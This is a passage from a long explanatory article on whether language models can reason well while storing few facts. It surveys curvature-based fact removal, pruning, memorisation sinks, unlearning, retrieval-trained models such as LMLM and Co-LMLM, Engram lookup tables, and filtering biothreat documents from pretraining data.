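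Ma and Hewitt then used reinforcement learning to train the model on a set of trivia questions, rewarding it for correct answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same collection, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions people had typed into Google, none of which it had trained on. The model can't have learned many of the answers to the new questions from the training questions, so it must mostly have been getting better at using facts it already stored.

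It is less clear that the model was reasoning better. Its written thoughts became only slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and on questions it had previously got wrong and now got right, it often just reached the answer sooner. Searching its memory better also doesn't help a model recall facts it never learned. On SimpleQA, a set of especially hard factual questions, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

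Recall and reasoning therefore work together, which makes it harder to measure either one alone. But a model can reason fairly well even if its recall is poor. Ma and Hewitt also tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had produced by distillation. It answered only 13% of the trivia questions correctly, about a fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's score. On competition mathematics it scored 65%, compared with 81% for the larger model.

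This small model's results are some of the best evidence for Karpathy's idea, since it recalled few facts and could still solve most of the mathematics problems. But it learned from a much larger model, so the result bears only on the reading in which a model stores few facts. Facts about the world also hardly matter in competition mathematics, and models get a lot of practice at it. The same small model might do much worse on a legal dispute, even if it were given all the relevant laws.

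## Removing stored facts from a trained model

A developer who wants a model that reasons well but stores few facts could train a large one on the web as usual and then delete the facts. If the model could still reason afterward, then general reasoning can be trained without passing on knowledge, in the sense of storing few facts, at least for the kinds of reasoning the model kept. That result would also ease Goedecke's worry that reasoning depends on the same weights that hold trivia.

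Finding the facts is the hard part, because a model spreads them over many weights, and one weight may affect its predictions on thousands of unrelated texts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues looked for them by measuring how the loss responds to changes in the weights. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Its plainer account of the research, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, connects it to Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core.

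### Sharp and flat directions

A direction, in this research, is a way of changing many weights at once, such as raising one weight by 2 for every 1 that another falls. After training, the weights are usually close to a point where a small change in any direction increases the loss. Curvature measures how quickly it increases:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of change)²

A change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 when the curvature is 2 and by 1 when the curvature is 200.

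When researchers average the curvature of the loss over many texts, they find that memories are stored in the flatter directions, not the sharpest ones. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised text is sharply curved, so a slight change to the weights can stop a model from reciting a phone number, for example.

Suppose one direction only helps the model recite a phone number that appears in one text out of 1,000. Its curvature might be 200 for that text and zero for the rest, for an average of 0.2. Another direction helps the model match verbs to their subjects and has a curvature of 2 for every text. The phone number's direction is 100 times sharper on its own text but ten times flatter on average. Other memorised texts mostly depend on different directions, so their curvature doesn't add up to much in any one direction.

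Merullo and colleagues therefore expected the flat directions to hold mostly memories. Deleting those directions should do little harm to abilities the model uses all the time.

### Deleting the flat directions

The test used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. The edits changed its MLP layers, which contain weight matrices (grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another).

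The researchers first ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each matrix, they recorded which patterns of numbers went in and how sensitive the loss was to patterns in the numbers that came out. They then rewrote the matrix so that each entry shows how strongly one input pattern produces one output pattern. The curvature for an entry is roughly:

strength of the input pattern × sensitivity of the loss to the output pattern

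This shortcut, known as K-FAC, avoids calculating a separate number for every pair of weights in the matrix, which would be far too expensive.

Suppose a matrix has two input patterns, with strengths 3 and 1, and two output patterns, with sensitivities 4 and 1. Its four entries have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 20. To keep 60% of the total, the researchers would keep only the first entry and set the other three to zero. They would then convert the matrix back to its usual form, which takes up as much space as before the edit.

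Merullo and colleagues applied this 60% threshold to two of the matrices in each of three late layers. They chose the layers and the threshold by testing different settings on passages they knew the model had memorised.

### What the model lost

To test recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of memorised training passages and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also asked it to finish historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings. The table gives scores out of 100 on these and other tests.

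| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Finishing historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Trivia with a relevant page supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
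| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |
| True/false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Putting three objects in order from clues | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Putting seven objects in order from clues | 32.8 | 30.4 |

Deleting flat directions nearly eliminated recitation of the training passages and left most of the logic scores about the same. An older method, BalancedSubnet, is given a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. It reduced recitation of similar passages to 6%, but the model could still finish 60% of the quotations. Deleting flat directions removed many more of the memories that were not on the list.

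However, the edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase of about a quarter of a bit per token. The model also kept most of its facts. It still answered about five-sixths as many trivia questions from memory as before, so it was far from a core that has to look most things up.

The evidence that the edited model reasoned as well as before has weaknesses too. On a test of whether arguments are valid, its score fell from 54% to 52%, but guessing would give 50%, so it had little ability to lose. The gain on true/false expressions is 12 questions out of 250. Merullo and colleagues print one question that only the edited model answered correctly, but it made the same mistake as the original, working out "False or not True" as true. It got the right answer only because it then combined this result with the rest of the expression differently.

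### Why arithmetic suffered

Arithmetic is a general procedure, so it should have survived if the edit had separated memories from procedures. In one of the school problems, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out 20, 80 and 160 and added them to get 260. The edited model wrote the same steps but gave the total as 220.

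Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, much as people memorise the times tables. Or it may calculate the answers using precise mechanisms that most text never uses, and which would therefore be flat on average, just like a memory. Either explanation could be right. Earlier studies of how language models add numbers have found evidence both for collections of narrow rules and for a more systematic method.

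The second explanation shows a limit of the whole approach, because curvature measures how widely the model uses something, not whether it is a fact or a method. Consistent with this, the edited model could still name Paris as the capital of France. It remained about as good at naming countries' largest cities, which come up often, but its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

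This partly suits a cognitive core, since Karpathy would like to keep common knowledge and lose obscure facts. But it would probably also remove methods that few texts use. DENDRAL's rules for interpreting mass spectra, for example, would score much like trivia on this test. A core could use a calculator for sums, but not every specialised method has such an easy replacement.

What counts as widely used also depends on which texts researchers use to measure curvature. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using a small network for classifying photographs. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which the network could only memorize. When they measured curvature on correctly labelled images, keeping the sharpest directions across the whole network preserved its ability to classify photographs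 better than its memory of the wrong labels. When they included mislabelled images in the measurement, this difference no longer held across the whole network, although it remained in some individual layers.

The choice of layer also mattered. In a related experiment, the network had to memorise 500 images of random noise. When the researchers kept only about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs stayed close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise fell below 30%. In the last layer, both accuracies rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so they could not remove the memorised noise there without also losing accuracy on photographs.

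Removing memorised data sometimes improved these networks. Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to work out the rule connecting pairs of numbers in a prompt. The transformers became good at new rules, then got worse at them as they memorised the training rules. Removing flat directions from one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost ability. Merullo and colleagues similarly improved an image model trained with 10% random labels, raising its accuracy on new images from 67% to 72%.

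This gives some support to Karpathy's suspicion that memory gets in the way. But the image models had memorised false labels, which they should do better without, and it's less clear that forgetting true facts would help. Bernstein and colleagues think their results support the possibility of "intelligent yet ignorant" models, but warn that the pattern may change in larger networks.

### Shrinking a model

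Making a model smaller is a cruder way to remove facts. If facts take up more room than methods, as the estimates of storage capacity suggest, a shrinking model should lose the facts first.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, tested this by pruning models with up to 33 billion parameters, which means setting some of their weights to zero. They measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5%. The limit was about 30% when the models answered trivia questions from memory, and 50% or 60%, depending on the questions, when the prompt contained the answer. It was 70% when the prompt contradicted what the models had learned and they had to follow the prompt. The models could also lose about 60% of their weights and still use examples in the prompt to learn a simple rule for sorting numbers into two groups.

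Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared large models with smaller ones that had never been pruned, so the order in which abilities fail isn't just a side effect of pruning. However, finding an answer in a passage or learning a simple rule takes much less reasoning than solving a long problem.

The results differ on longer problems. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, instead of scattered weights, and then trained each shortened model on answers written by the original. A Llama model recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, but only 63% on tests that required written answers, such as mathematics and programming.

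Training the shortened Llama on school mathematics didn't fully restore its ability to solve such problems. It solved 51.5% of new problems after the training, compared with 79.3% for the original. Removing just one of the middle layers also made the model much worse at sums like (7 + 5) − 6, which it had to answer with a single token. Long answers give a damaged model more chances to go wrong, but that is probably only part of the reason for the loss. Removing layers also made models lose track of brackets in computer code.

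In these experiments, models lost some procedures before they lost the knowledge. A model processes text one layer at a time, so removing a layer removes a step from its calculations. Pruning scattered weights keeps every step but leaves less room for detail. This may explain why the two methods do different damage, and it suggests that a small core would still need many layers.

Some parts of a model seem to contribute more to recitation than to anything else. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing attention heads that contribute little to predicting ordinary text reduced how much of the training data models could recite. Removing heads at random also reduced recitation, but it badly damaged the models. A drop in recitation is informative only if the model still works, because a broken model can't recite anything.

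### Memorisation sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, argue that ordinary training makes memorised text hard to remove. They trained a model on 20,000 different children's stories and another 100 that it saw 128 times each. In a second version, they added random tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorised text, which worked better for the random tokens than for the stories. Removing the stories also did more damage to the model's ability to predict new ones, presumably because the model had used its general knowledge of stories to memorise them.

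Ghosal and colleagues tried reserving some neurons for the repeated stories and training the rest only on the other stories, but this failed in two ways. Most of the network couldn't learn from the repeated stories, so the model predicted new ones less well. The two groups of neurons also became dependent on each other during training, so switching off the reserved neurons still harmed the model's performance.

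Their own method lets most of the neurons learn from every text. In the first experiments, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer were always active. The remaining 30% were memorisation sinks. Each text's identification number determined which sinks were active, so the same ones were active whenever that text was repeated.

The shared neurons could still start to memorise a story, but training on other texts would tend to overwrite the memory before the story appeared again. Most other texts didn't use that story's combination of sinks, so the memory lasted longer there. Once the sinks could predict the story, the shared neurons also had less error to correct. Each text used a different set of sinks, so the shared neurons couldn't come to depend on any one set.

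At the end, the researchers switched off all the sinks. The model then predicted new stories about as well as one trained normally, and better than one that had never seen the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about two-thirds of what it would have been without memorisation. In larger models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories.

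So the shared neurons learned something general from the repeated stories without keeping all of the wording. This is the best evidence in this line of work that a model can benefit from an example and then lose much of its memory of that example. But some of the memory remained, and the method requires someone to identify which texts are repeats. The method still worked when 10% of the identification numbers were wrong, but much less well when 50% were wrong.

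The method also removes passages rather than facts. Thousands of pages with different identification numbers mention that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Each page would activate different sinks, but the shared neurons would be trained on the fact repeatedly and learn it as they learn a rule of grammar. Ghosal and colleagues suggest grouping texts by topic instead, which might make it possible to remove knowledge of a whole subject, but they have not tested this.

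### Suppressed or gone

Methods for making a trained model forget something are called unlearning. A common one trains the model to do badly on the text it should forget. The model can then appear to have forgotten the text when it hasn't. After Merullo and colleagues used BalancedSubnet, the model often responded to the start of a memorised passage by writing "measure measure measure". A model that had never seen the passage would have attempted a sensible continuation, so this one must still have recognised the passage in some way.

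Unlearning also tends to harm general ability. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports that recitation fell from 89% to 7% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but perplexity on other text rose by half. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that such trade-offs arise because facts are entangled with the way models represent language.

A stricter test is whether the facts return after a little more training. Suppose a developer makes a model forget 1,000 birthdays. A tester then trains it briefly on 500 of them and asks for the other 500. Nobody can work out one stranger's birthday from another's, so if the model gets many of the other 500 right, they must still have been in its weights, and the unlearning had only made them harder to retrieve. If the model does no better than guessing, that is some evidence that the birthdays are gone, though a different kind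 of training might still bring them back.

Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have passed a test like this, and they expect that memorised text would tend to return after further training, as it has with other methods. They found that just moving the position of the prompt raised the average number of tokens that the edited model recited correctly from 6.6 to 13.3. Some of the memory had clearly survived, perhaps in layers that they hadn't edited.

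Whether it matters that a fact is hidden rather than removed depends on what the developer wants. For ordinary use, a model that can't produce a fact when asked can be treated as not storing it. But if the fact is still in the weights, the experiment hasn't shown that the model can reason without it, and the developer hasn't freed any space. Hiding a dangerous fact also gives little protection from someone who can retrain the model.

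### Whether the facts were needed on the way

Even if a developer permanently deleted every fact and the model still reasoned well, it would have learned to reason while it had those facts. It may have needed them to learn reasoning, as pupils need practice sums that they later forget.

Memorisation does begin early enough to play such a part. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed the Pythia family of models through training. In a model with a billion parameters, the loss on passages it would eventually memorise diverged from the loss on similar passages within the first 1% of training. After 10,000 steps, the model could predict more than 80% of the tokens in those passages, while its score on a basic grammar test was just reaching its first plateau.

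The timing shows that the model began to memorise before it had learned grammar, but not that memorising helped it learn grammar. Both could result from seeing a lot of text. Eichin and colleagues also tracked only 32 passages of each kind, and grammar is very different from general reasoning. In other experiments the order was different. Bernstein and colleagues' transformers performed best on new rules before they had memorised the old ones, and the networks that Lee and No trained on many DNA tables learned the rule before the random digits.

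Removing facts after training can't show whether a model needs them to learn to reason, because they may already have helped it learn. To test this, researchers have to keep the model from storing facts, or from seeing them at all, during training.

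## Keeping facts outside the model from the start

Developers can train a model to look up facts as it writes, instead of deleting them from a finished model. The training text still contains many names and dates, but training puts little pressure on the model to store them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell tried this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). They later changed "large memory" to "limited memory", and LMLM is the abbreviation for both.

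### One sentence, step by step

Zhao and colleagues give the example "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica to Letizia Bonaparte". Part of this sentence applies to everyone, since every person has a mother and was born somewhere on some date. The researchers want the model to keep this common knowledge in its weights. The date, the town and the mother's name are specific to Napoleon, so they go into a database.

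The first step is to mark the facts in the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked them in a small set of passages, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned from these examples to mark the rest. Each fact consists of a thing, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. The database ended up with 54.6 million facts.

The second step inserts a database call into the text just before each fact. This table shows the resulting sequence for the opening of the Napoleon sentence and which parts of it count towards the loss.

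| Part of the training text | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes |
| A marker that opens the call | Yes |
| The query: "Napoleon", "Birth Date" | Yes |
| A marker that asks for the value | Yes |
| The returned value: "August 15, 1769" | No |
| A marker that closes the call | No |
| "August 15, 1769", from the original sentence | Yes |

Leaving the returned value out of the loss is the crucial step. A random birth date carries about 16 bits, and an ordinary model can remove them from its loss only by memorising the date. An LMLM isn't penalised for failing to predict the returned value. It does have to predict the date that follows, but it can copy that from a few tokens earlier, so memorising the date would reduce its loss by almost nothing.

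When the finished model reaches a fact, for example after writing "Napoleon was born on", it opens a call and writes a query. A search program inserts the value of the closest match in the database, and the model continues from there. If no entry is similar enough, the program inserts "unknown".

### What the lookups changed

Zhao and colleagues trained a pair of models at each of four sizes, one on text with the calls and an ordinary one on the same text without them. They had the models write short biographies and checked what share of the statements a trusted source supported. They also tested whether the models could complete sentences with a missing fact. The table gives the results, in percent, for the largest pair and some well-known models.

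| Model | Parameters | Supported statements in biographies | Missing facts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM without its database | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 21.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 |

With its database, the LMLM nearly matched a model 18 times its size. This comparison somewhat favors the LMLM, because the model and its database both came entirely from Wikipedia, which suits these tests, while the larger models learned from the wider web. The researchers also made lookups more likely in the biography test and forced one at each missing fact. A comparison with its ordinary twin is fairer, and the LMLM did much better than the twin on biographies.

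The models trained to look up facts also predicted text better than their ordinary counterparts. Their perplexity on new Wikipedia articles was about two points lower on average, even when they wrote their own queries and sometimes got wrong answers back. The test told the models where to make each call, but their perplexity was also lower on a measure that took the writing of the queries into account. Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning to look up a fact is easier than learning the fact.

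On five tests of common sense and school science, the largest LMLM averaged 37.8% and its twin 37.7%. The other pairs were almost as close. But guessing would average 30.7%, so both models had little ability that could be lost, and the tests involve little extended reasoning. Zhao and colleagues say that supporting more complex reasoning is still an open problem for their method.

Without the database, the LMLM completed fewer facts than its twin, which suggests that its weights hold fewer. It still completed 38.5% of the facts, though some are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. The gap in scores may exaggerate the gap in stored facts, since a model that has always relied on lookups could do badly without them even if its weights held the answer.

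A test with 200 invented authors provides better evidence. When an ordinary model was trained on facts about them, its loss on the answers fell quickly. A model trained with the LMLM method kept a high loss on the values returned by the database, as expected if it wasn't memorising them. The researchers then deleted the database entries for 5% of the authors. On questions about those authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never trained on them, and the model did as well as before on everything else. The facts therefore seem never to have entered its weights.

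### Asking without words

An LMLM can store only facts that fit its three-part form, and it must write every query in words. Co-LMLM, the newer version by Feldman and colleagues, removes both limits. It stores facts as short pieces of ordinary text. When the model reaches a fact, it produces a single marker, and the search program uses the network's internal state at that point, a long list of numbers, as the query. This state can reflect everything the model has read so far, whereas a written query contains only a few words.

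The internal state has to become a good query, so training adds a second loss. Every marked fact comes with a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The network reads both the document and the question. Let f be its state at the fact's marker, q its state at the end of the matching question, and qₖ its state at the end of each question in the current batch. The extra loss is:

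−log [ exp(f·q / τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ / τ) ]

Here f·q measures how similar two states are, from −1 to 1, and τ is a constant that Feldman and colleagues set to 0.07. Suppose a fact's similarity is 0.8 to the right question and 0.5 and 0.4 to two others. The fraction is about 98%, so the loss is close to zero. If the 0.8 and 0.5 were swapped, the fraction would be about 1% and the loss would be large. Training therefore pulls each fact's state towards its own question and away from the others. It also applies the formula in the other direction, from questions to facts.

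The table gives results, in percent, for models with 360 million parameters. PopQA consists of questions about little-known people and works. The LMLM in the table is a stronger version that Feldman and colleagues built for the comparison.

| Model and training text | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | Missing facts completed | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Wikipedia | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
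| LMLM, Wikipedia | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM, Wikipedia | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary, Wikipedia and web | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM, Wikipedia and web | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| The same Co-LMLM without its store | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Co-LMLM is a small model, but it scored about the same on SimpleQA as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had a store of 240 million facts to search, though, while SimpleQA is meant to measure what models know from memory.

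Without the store, the model scored about half as high as the ordinary model on TriviaQA but almost the same on PopQA. An ordinary model of this size contains so few obscure facts that there are hardly any to move into the store.

For the Wikipedia models, perplexity on Simple English Wikipedia articles fell from 14.0 to 10.5. On general language tests, the Co-LMLM trained on both Wikipedia and web text averaged 55.1%, and the matching ordinary model averaged 55.0%. The Co-LMLM trained only on Wikipedia did slightly worse than its ordinary counterpart, averaging 40.6% against 41.8%. As with the LMLM, there is no sign that moving facts out of the model made it reason better.

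An ordinary model can also look facts up without any special training. When Feldman and colleagues searched Wikipedia and put four relevant passages in the prompt, the ordinary web-trained model's score rose from 18.6% to 42.5% on TriviaQA and from 50.5% to 86.4% on missing facts, both higher than Co-LMLM's. Co-LMLM stayed ahead on PopQA and SimpleQA, and did better still when it had the passages too. Since a search engine can provide access to facts, the main advantage of training with a store from the start is that the model has less need to memorize them.

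### Memory blocks for rare topics

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Apple that keeps facts in weights but loads only the weights relevant to a topic. A small "anchor" model is always active, alongside a large bank of memory blocks. A program sorts 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, then repeatedly splits each group into 16 smaller ones, giving four levels in total. Each group can have its own block, and the system loads the blocks for the groups that best match the question.

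In the smallest version, each block adds neurons to every layer of the anchor: 256 neurons for a group at the first level, 64 at the second and 16 at the third. A question therefore loads 336 extra neurons per layer. The whole bank has

16 × 256 + 256 × 64 + 4,096 × 16 = 86,016

neurons per layer, or 256 times as many. In parameters, an anchor of 160 million loads 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion. On a phone, the anchor could stay in fast memory while most of the bank sat in slower storage.

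The idea resembles the memorisation sinks described in the previous section. Training on a document changes only its own blocks and the anchor, so a page about cooking can't overwrite what a chemistry block has stored. But Pouransari and colleagues want to use the memories instead of switching them off.

The system was especially good at rare facts. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right when asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that came up least often in its training text. With memory blocks about a tenth of its size, it got 83%. In a version with a 410-million-parameter anchor, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy on all the elements from 70% to 20%, which shows that the blocks held much of this knowledge.

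Pouransari and colleagues also trained one generic block, the same size as the fetched ones, and used it for every question. This control shows how much of any improvement comes from fetching the right block rather than from having more parameters. The table gives average scores in percent. The specific-knowledge tests include trivia and school science, and the common-knowledge tests mostly involve understanding a passage or sentence.

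| Anchor parameters | Specific knowledge, generic block | Specific knowledge, fetched blocks | Common knowledge, generic block | Common knowledge, fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.7 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| 410 million | 41.8 | 45.9 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 51.3 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Fetching the right blocks raised scores by about four points on specific knowledge and by less than one point on common knowledge. The anchor seems to hold most of what a model needs to understand a passage, as intended.

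Moving rare facts out may also free up capacity in the anchor for other uses. The 410-million-parameter anchor with its generic block scored 55.5% on common knowledge, while an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text scored 53.2%. Pouransari and colleagues call this result preliminary. The generic block also added 50 million parameters, which may explain part of the difference.

We can learn little about harder reasoning from their experiments, and they leave it to future work. The anchors also began with ordinary pretraining on 1.1 trillion tokens of web text. Training the smallest anchor and its memories together from the start gave slightly worse results with the same amount of text. Apparently a model should learn some of the language before it gets a separate store for facts.

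### A lookup table for familiar phrases

DeepSeek's *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a lookup improves reasoning. It argues that ordinary models waste their early layers on recognising familiar phrases. When one model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", its first two layers treat "Wales" as a country. The model recognises the phrase as a title by the fourth layer and doesn't identify Diana until the sixth. A lookup table could supply the same information in one step.

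The Engram system takes the last two or three tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn them into positions in a very large table. Each entry is a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The same phrase can mean different things, and two phrases can share an entry by accident, so the network compares the entry with its representation of the text so far. It then multiplies the entry by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the entry doesn't fit the text.

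DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small sub-networks and use only a few for each token. The researchers replaced 17 of the 72 experts in one model with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both versions had 26.7 billion parameters in total, did the same amount of calculation per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third version had a table more than three times as large. The results table gives scores out of 100.

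| Test | No table | Table, same total size | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
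| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

With the total size fixed, the table raised scores on the reasoning, mathematics and programming tests by two to five points. Surprisingly, it helped less with trivia and hardly at all with obscure facts. A table indexed by two or three tokens is good for recognising names and stock phrases but has no entry for a question like "Who directed this film?"

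Cheng and colleagues think the model with a table reasons better because it has more layers left for reasoning. When they compared the two models' layers, the fifth layer of the model with a table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without one. But the model with a table was also slightly better at predicting text of every kind, so its reasoning scores might have risen just because it was a better model overall.

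They partly dealt with this by stopping the pretraining of the model with a table early, when its loss matched that of the finished model without one. After both models had the same extra training on long texts, the one with a table scored 87.2 on tracking variables through a long text, compared with 77.0 for the other. That supports their explanation, though tracking variables is a narrow skill.

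The gains also depend on reserving most of the capacity for calculation. In smaller models, the best split put about 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle at any one moment in the table. A model with 60% of these parameters in the table did no better than one without a table.

Engram's results are some of the best evidence for Karpathy's suspicion that memory work gets in the way of thinking, but they don't support his proposal to make models know less. Engram keeps everything it has learned, including the contents of the table, and its total size is unchanged. The improvement came from giving the model a way to remember that takes less computation.

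### Help from larger models

Small models often depend on larger ones for their training data, so knowledge can enter that way too. The small DeepSeek model that Ma and Hewitt tested, which was good at mathematics but poor at trivia, is an extreme case because it learned from solutions written by a much larger model. It didn't have to discover the methods in those solutions itself, and it is hard to tell how many facts came with them.

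LMLM and Co-LMLM received a different kind of help. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked facts in 60,000 documents for Co-LMLM, and two smaller models learned to do the same for the rest. In the final training data, every marked fact is an exact piece of the original document, so Gemini could not add new facts that way. It mainly passed on its judgement about which words state a fact and what question each one answers. That judgement takes a good deal of knowledge, such as knowing that "monthly" can be a fact about a magazine and that a general's birthplace is worth asking about.

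Feldman and colleagues had an AI system check 790 of the marks, and it found that 89% were on real facts that had not already been marked in the same document. Only 19 of the 723 facts in those documents had no mark. A few of the questions contained facts themselves. For example, one asked what position the scientist Arun Kumar Sharma held "before becoming a reader", which reveals a later promotion. Mistakes like this let some facts into the weights, though far fewer than ordinary training does.

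### Which facts can move out

A date of birth is easy to keep outside the model because it is short, follows an obvious cue, and hardly helps predict anything else. The same is true of atomic numbers and the names of authors and chief executives.

The knowledge a model needs to form its queries is harder to keep outside it. One of Zhao and colleagues' models began a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura by looking up his "position". That query would make little sense for a novelist, so the model had apparently inferred his profession before it consulted the database. It could have learned to do so because the queries in its training text still count towards the loss. The ordinary version of the model, which had no database, described Ko Itakura as an ancient Japanese settlement.

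Most of Co-LMLM's mistakes happened at this stage. Feldman and colleagues checked 100 of its answers to PopQA questions and found 45 errors. In 32, the search returned the wrong fact. In 12, the model never searched for the right one, and in one, it found the right fact but didn't use it. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, it retrieved facts about a photography magazine. When asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the screenwriter.

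Some of these errors are easy to fix. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised the TriviaQA score from 36.9% to 43.3%. Others come from questions that can't be answered without more information, such as who wrote *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books. But a forced lookup works only when someone else has already decided that a fact is missing. In open-ended work, the model has to detect the missing fact itself, and facts it has already learned can help it choose where to look, as they did when models navigated between linked pages about real people and places.

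Common sense is a poor candidate for the same reason. A model reading "The box is in the pen" could look up the size of a writing pen, but it would first have to suspect that size mattered. Even a model with a billion parameters probably has room for millions of facts like this, so keeping them outside gains little.

Specialised knowledge is harder to keep outside the model. To use DENDRAL's rules for interpreting NMR data, a model has to combine them with the measurements and with each other, so it can't simply copy them into a sentence. Zhao and colleagues say that they don't yet have a good format for knowledge beyond facts about particular things. Co-LMLM can store longer pieces of text, but it was tested mostly on questions whose answers are names, dates and places. A model could fetch a page of rules and try to follow it, but that takes much more skill than copying a date.

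All of these models also read the facts during training. An LMLM doesn't have to predict the returned date of Napoleon's birth, but it still reads that date, along with the rest of the text about him. Reading millions of such examples may have helped it learn how biographies work and how people reason about the things they describe.

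## Leaving a subject out of the training data

A developer worried about biological weapons might want a model that is good at almost everything except making them. One way to get such a model is to remove the relevant documents before pretraining. The model should then never see the facts they contain. If it turned out as capable as other models, general ability would not depend on knowing that subject.

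### Filtering out biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers on topics related to biological threats, and ended up with a list of 6,178. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8% of the documents used for most of the training and 9% of a smaller, more selective set used at the end. For the final set, a weaker filter passed documents with two or more terms to a small classifier and discarded only those the classifier flagged, about 5% of the set.

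In one test, the list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The strong filter therefore also removed a lot of harmless text. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models went through a little of their text twice.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original exam, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each one. The table gives scores in percent. Guessing would score about 25% on the first two tests.

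| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biological threats, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Continuing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

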